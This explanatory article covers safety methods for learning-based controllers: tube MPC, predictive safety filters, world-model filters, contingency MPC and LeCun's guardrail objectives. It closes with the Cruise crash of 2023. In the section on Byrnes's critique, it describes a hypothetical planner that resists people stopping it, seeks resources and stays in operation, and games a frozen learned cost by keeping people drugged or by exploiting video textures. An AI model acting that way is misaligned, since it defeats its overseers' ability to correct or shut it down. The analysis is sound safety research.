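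Some versions start every plan from the measured position and tighten the limits step by step, to 1, 0.9, 0.86, 0.844 and so on. The designer then has to show that an allowed plan still exists after a disturbance, a property called recursive feasibility. As *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains, the disturbance moves the starting point, so the controller cannot reuse the old plan unchanged. It can correct the old plan, and the tightened limits leave exactly enough room for the corrections.

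| Step of the new plan | Old limit for that moment | Largest remaining shift | Sum | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.016 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The new plan also needs one action beyond the end of the old one. As in the stability proof, a terminal set provides this action, but the state must now stay in that set despite disturbances.

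The safety guarantee holds only if the error bound is correct. If w can reach 0.15, the deviation can reach 0.25. A vehicle with a planned position of 0.833 could then be at 0.983 after one such error and at 1.043, past the limit, after two. The controller can detect the problem before the collision by calculating w after each step as x⁺ − x − u. A value of 0.15 after the first step proves that the bound is wrong, so the controller should stop relying on it. It would get no such warning if a single error were large enough to cross the whole margin.

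A bound that is too cautious also restricts the plan more than necessary. With |w| ≤ 0.3, the plan can't go past 0.5 or use actions above 0.7. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the uncertainty in the model's parameters from data and build the tube from the estimate. They prove that the controller stays within its limits with high probability, but only for linear systems, and they still assume a bound on outside disturbances. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) handle nonlinear systems with a statistical model that gives confidence intervals for whole trajectories. Their guarantee holds only if the statistical model is reliable.

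An assessor should check whether such a probability applies to each step or to the whole run. If a bound holds with 99% probability at each step, and the steps are independent, it holds throughout a run of 100 steps only 37% of the time.

### Filters that require a backup plan

A tube protects a planner that someone has designed around it. A safety filter can protect any controller, including a learned network that has no plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that works as follows:

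1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan that stays within the limits, ends in a known safe set, and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one.
3. If it finds such a plan, it carries out the first action. This is the proposed action itself whenever that action is safe.
4. If it finds none, it searches again with a horizon one step shorter. When the model is right, the rest of the previous backup plan is always available.
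5. If the horizon shrinks to zero, the system is in the safe set, and a simple controller that can keep it there takes over.

Suppose each action between −1 and 1 changes a cart's speed by that amount, and the cart then moves a distance equal to its new speed. There is a wall just beyond position 10. The safe set consists of the states in which the cart is standing still at position 10 or below. The cart has a speed of 2, and the learned controller always proposes full acceleration.

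| Position | Where the cart would stop after +1 and full braking | Action the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | +1 |
| 5 | 11 | +0.67 |
| 7 | 13 | 0 |
| 8 | 14 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 15 | −1 |

Checking only the next position would not be enough. From position 5, full acceleration takes the cart to position 8, which is still allowed, but at a speed of 3 the cart can no longer stop in time.

Now suppose the brakes reduce the speed by only 0.8 per step. From position 4, the filter allows the +1, and the cart reaches position 7 with a speed of 3. The filter then brakes fully, but the cart reaches 9.2 with a speed of 2.2, and no plan can stop it before the wall. A filter that assumed the weaker brakes would have allowed only +0.7 at position 4. The error first appears when the cart needs its brakes, because a controller that mostly accelerates collects no data on braking. An assessor should therefore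 test the backup manoeuvre as well as the model's accuracy in normal operation.

To allow for model error, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the backup plan. The tightening after i steps is

ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ),

where ε depends on the size of the error and ρ on how quickly a controller can correct deviations. With ε = 0.1 and √ρ = 0.4, this gives 0.1, 0.14 and 0.156, the same sequence as the vehicle's tube. The filter can also restrict its plans to states and actions where the model's error is known to be small, so that the designer doesn't have to assume the largest error everywhere.

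Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the filtered system stays within its limits with a chosen probability. They assume an error bound that holds with that probability throughout the run, a safe set with its own controller, and a system that can correct small deviations. They illustrate the method on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. They also note that the filter could supervise a human driver, since it works with proposed actions from any source.

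*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers usually can't calculate large safe sets for nonlinear robots and approximate them instead, often with neural networks. If the approximation contains even one state without an allowed action that leads back into the set, the guarantee is lost. Making the set smaller doesn't necessarily help, because the smaller set may leave out states that the robot needed to move to next. The states in which the robot stands still form a safe set that engineers know exactly, but a robot that has to be able to stop within a short horizon moves slowly.

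When no plan reaches the safe set, many controllers accept one that misses it and add a penalty, but the robot can then drift out of the set and later break a limit. Lunardi and colleagues instead let the state leave the set only if it can return within a fixed number of steps, and they add a procedure for aborting safely. In simulations of a six-joint arm, their controllers broke fewer limits than existing methods. The set is still only an approximation of the true one, so a controller can fail to find a plan from a state it had classed as safe.

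### Filters inside a learned world model

A robot that works from camera images may have to get both its backup plan and its safe set from a learned model. A latent safety filter uses a value function trained to estimate how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best to avoid failing. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. If safety is measured by distance to the wall, the cart at position 8 with a speed of 3 has a value of −1, because even full braking takes it one unit past the wall.

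The value function learns from futures that the world model generates, so it inherits the model's mistakes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model of a simulated car without any data of the car entering a certain dangerous region. When they gave the model actions that led there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside the region, so a filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

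Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. Like other ensembles, it can miss an error that all its predictors share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and in their example UNISafe didn't prevent a collision. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the next observation. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, and judges the action by the lowest safety value within that radius.

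Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below, and the value can fall by at most 0.2 for each unit of distance. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest possible value is 0.4, so the filter allows the action. If recent errors raise the radius to 2, the lowest possible value is 0.1, so the filter takes over.

The researchers replayed recorded attempts on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with each filter switched on. When they delayed the camera images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled without finishing. Reports should therefore always give a filter's completion rate alongside its failure rate.

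Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety. They do prove a loose limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. For a 100-step run with their simulation settings, the limit is 47% of the steps, and it holds only with 95% probability and only if the run resembles the calibration runs. The method also can't respond to a model error until the error has affected at least one observation.

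### One model for performance and another for safety

A learned model may be more accurate than a simple one most of the time but occasionally much less accurate. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) uses both. Its planner uses a learned model to predict how well each candidate sequence of actions will perform, and a simple linear model with a known error bound to check that the sequence stays within the safety limits. It chooses the sequence with the best predicted performance among those that pass the check. If the learned model is badly wrong, the controller may waste energy or move the wrong way, but it stays within the limits.

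The more accurate learned model can be worse for checking the limits because its worst-case error can be larger. Suppose the simple model's prediction of the vehicle is off by at most 0.1 in either direction, and the learned model adds a correction within ±0.1. If the correction has the wrong sign, the learned prediction can be off by 0.2. A tube around it would have to extend 0.333 to either side, twice as far as a tube around the simple model.

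The guarantee now depends entirely on the bound on the simple model's error. Aswani and colleagues suggest estimating this bound from the errors that remain after fitting the model to data. These data may not include actions that the search later chooses, so an assessor should also test the model at the extremes of the allowed states and actions.

A single action sequence that must satisfy both models can be unnecessarily cautious, because it doesn't account for what the controller will learn from the next measurement. Contingency control uses two sequences that share only their first action. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021) tests this on a full-size automated car, where the second sequence had to avoid an obstacle that might suddenly appear.

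Suppose the wall in front of the cart is a gate, and the learned model predicts that it will open in time. The cart is at position 5 with a speed of 2.

| Plan | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| learned | +0.67, +1, … | drives through the open gate |
| conservative | +0.67, −1, −1, −0.67 | stops at 10 if the gate stays shut |

Using the learned model alone, the controller would have chosen +1, after which the cart could no longer stop before a closed gate. With only the conservative model, it would already be slowing the cart. When the plans for both models must share their first action, the cart keeps its speed up for as long as it can still stop, and the next measurement shows whether the gate has moved.

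Geurts, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *A Contingency Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Learning*, prove that this is safe if the conservative planner is recursively feasible for every error within its bound, the learned correction stays within the same bound, and the learned plan's limits are no stricter than the conservative plan's. After any allowed error, the conservative planner has a new plan, and the learned plan can copy it if nothing better exists, so the combined problem always has a solution.

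If the learned model breaks the second assumption, copying may no longer work. The researchers then replace the learned plan's limits with penalties but keep hard limits on the conservative plan. Safety then depends only on the first assumption, however inaccurate the learned model is. Because one search chooses both plans together, this design also avoids the abrupt switching caused by a filter that overrides a finished decision.

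In a simulated lane merge, the controlled car started with no data on how the other driver behaves and learned as it drove, planning five seconds ahead. The combined controller performed better than the conservative planner alone and kept the safety guarantee that the learned planner alone lacks. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) extends the shared first action to several agents, each of which keeps a fallback plan that ends at rest in a safe place.

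The merge also shows what happens when the bound is wrong. In the simulation, the other car's acceleration stays within ±0.5 m/s², so after two seconds its position is uncertain by one metre either way. A real driver who brakes at 3 m/s² would be six metres behind the expected position by then. The first sign would be a measured deceleration outside the assumed range, and the conservative planner might then have no allowed plan left. The controller can't safely fall back on the learned model at that point, because nothing checks that model's plans against a hard limit.

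### LeCun's guardrails

In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposes putting safety limits into the objective of a general-purpose planner. The planner runs the usual planning loop on a learned world model and plans at several levels of detail. A task objective measures how far the result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which cannot be changed once built in, penalize harm at every predicted state. In his slides, he calls the multistep version "identical to Model Predictive Control" and says that such systems would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

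The claim has some merit because a system trained on examples of good behaviour may behave differently in a new situation, whereas a planner applies its guardrail costs to every plan it evaluates, including plans for tasks nobody foresaw.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that nobody knows what costs to write. He is responding to LeCun's 2022 position paper, which describes a fixed "intrinsic cost" with terms for things such as pain, hunger, curiosity and the joy of nearby humans. A system penalized for hunger, in the form of an empty battery, has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. A curious system has a reason to prevent people from limiting what it explores. Byrnes argues that removing those two terms would not be enough, because almost any goal gives a capable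 planner some reason to gain resources and stay in operation.

The paper doesn't say how to calculate the terms meant to make the system kind, so Byrnes imagines one method. People label video frames according to whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the robot, and a network learns to predict the labels. Engineers then freeze this network and use it as a cost. A robot could get an excellent score by keeping people strapped to beds on a constant supply of heroin while they thank it. It might also discover video textures that the network scores highly. Freezing the network keeps the cost from drifting, but it also preserves every mistake that the search could exploit.

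Byrnes admits that LeCun may have had another method in mind, so the heroin example counts against Byrnes's reconstruction but not necessarily against LeCun's design. The general objection still holds, because any cost that a network learns from examples can be wrong in situations unlike those examples, and a search can find adversarial plans there. Byrnes calls the problem open rather than insoluble, and works on it himself.

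Even a perfectly specified guardrail can fail when the model is wrong, because the planner evaluates it on predictions. Suppose a robot saves 10 units of task cost by going through a crowd, and the guardrail adds a cost of 1,000 for hitting someone. In LeCun's slides, the planner can consider either the average outcome or the worst one. Whether the robot goes through the crowd then depends on the model's estimate of the risk.

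| Predicted chance of hitting someone | Average-case planner | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | goes around | goes around |
| 0.5% | goes through | goes around |
| 0 | goes through | goes through |

If the true risk is 2%, a model that underestimates it can mislead the average-case planner. Worst-case planning fixes the problem in the second row but not the one in the third, because the planner only considers outcomes that the model can generate. The car that jumped out of danger in the model of Seo and colleagues is an example of the third. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), an earlier version of the talk, lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve, along with preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain.

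The 2023 slides propose solving alignment through trial and error and testing in sandboxes. They compare writing objectives for machines to making laws, which people have long done for organisations more capable than any individual. Trial and error works well when testers can see failures and recover from them, but less well when a planner behaves differently outside the sandbox. Laws also rely on courts and police to catch those who find loopholes.

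Many guardrails need no theory of human welfare. An engineer can specify an exact limit on a robot's speed, a gripper's force or a reactor's temperature, and a sensor can measure it. For such limits, tubes, filters and conservative second models can turn a guardrail cost into a guarantee, provided the error bound and the safe set are right. "Safe by design" reasonably describes a system whose designers have established those conditions. It doesn't yet describe a general assistant whose guardrails include not deceiving or harming people, because nobody has an exact cost function for those guardrails or an error bound for predictions about them.

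LeCun is now pursuing the design at AMI Labs, a company he co-founded. The company says on its website that it is building world models that let systems plan "subject to safety guardrails", for uses such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. LeCun presents the complete architecture as a long-term vision in *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture. The planning results in the lecture come from DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWM, which have no guardrail costs, so the results don't show whether such costs work. Industrial process control is a sensible place to start because engineers can often measure the quantities they need to limit.

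### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA that November, Cruise explained that the car's collision detection system had classified the crash as a side impact. The car's response to a side impact was to pull out of traffic, but after a collision like this one it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed the response.

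Exponent, an engineering firm hired to analyse the crash, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour. Her body was obstructing one of the wheels, and the car stopped after it detected the resulting abnormal difference between its wheel speeds. A simple comparison of measured with expected motion ended a manoeuvre that the perception system had failed to prevent.

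According to the reports, the dragging happened because the car misjudged the situation and responded in a way that was safe only if its estimate was right. The reports do not describe a search that exploited errors in a learned model, so the crash is not evidence of an adversarial plan. A human driver caused the first impact, and one crash cannot show whether planners with learned parts are more dangerous than human drivers or other controllers. Cruise estimated that before the software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 to 100 million miles.

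The crash does show that a fallback needs the same scrutiny as the normal plan. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, and a safety filter whose safe set consisted of parked states would have approved the manoeuvre. A better planner would have compared the responses under each possible explanation of the impact. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. A controller that considers only the most likely explanation pulls over even when that chance is 40%.

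Before deployment, an assessor can give the controller each wrong classification in turn and record what its fallback does. This test needs complete logs of both what happened and what the software concluded. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.
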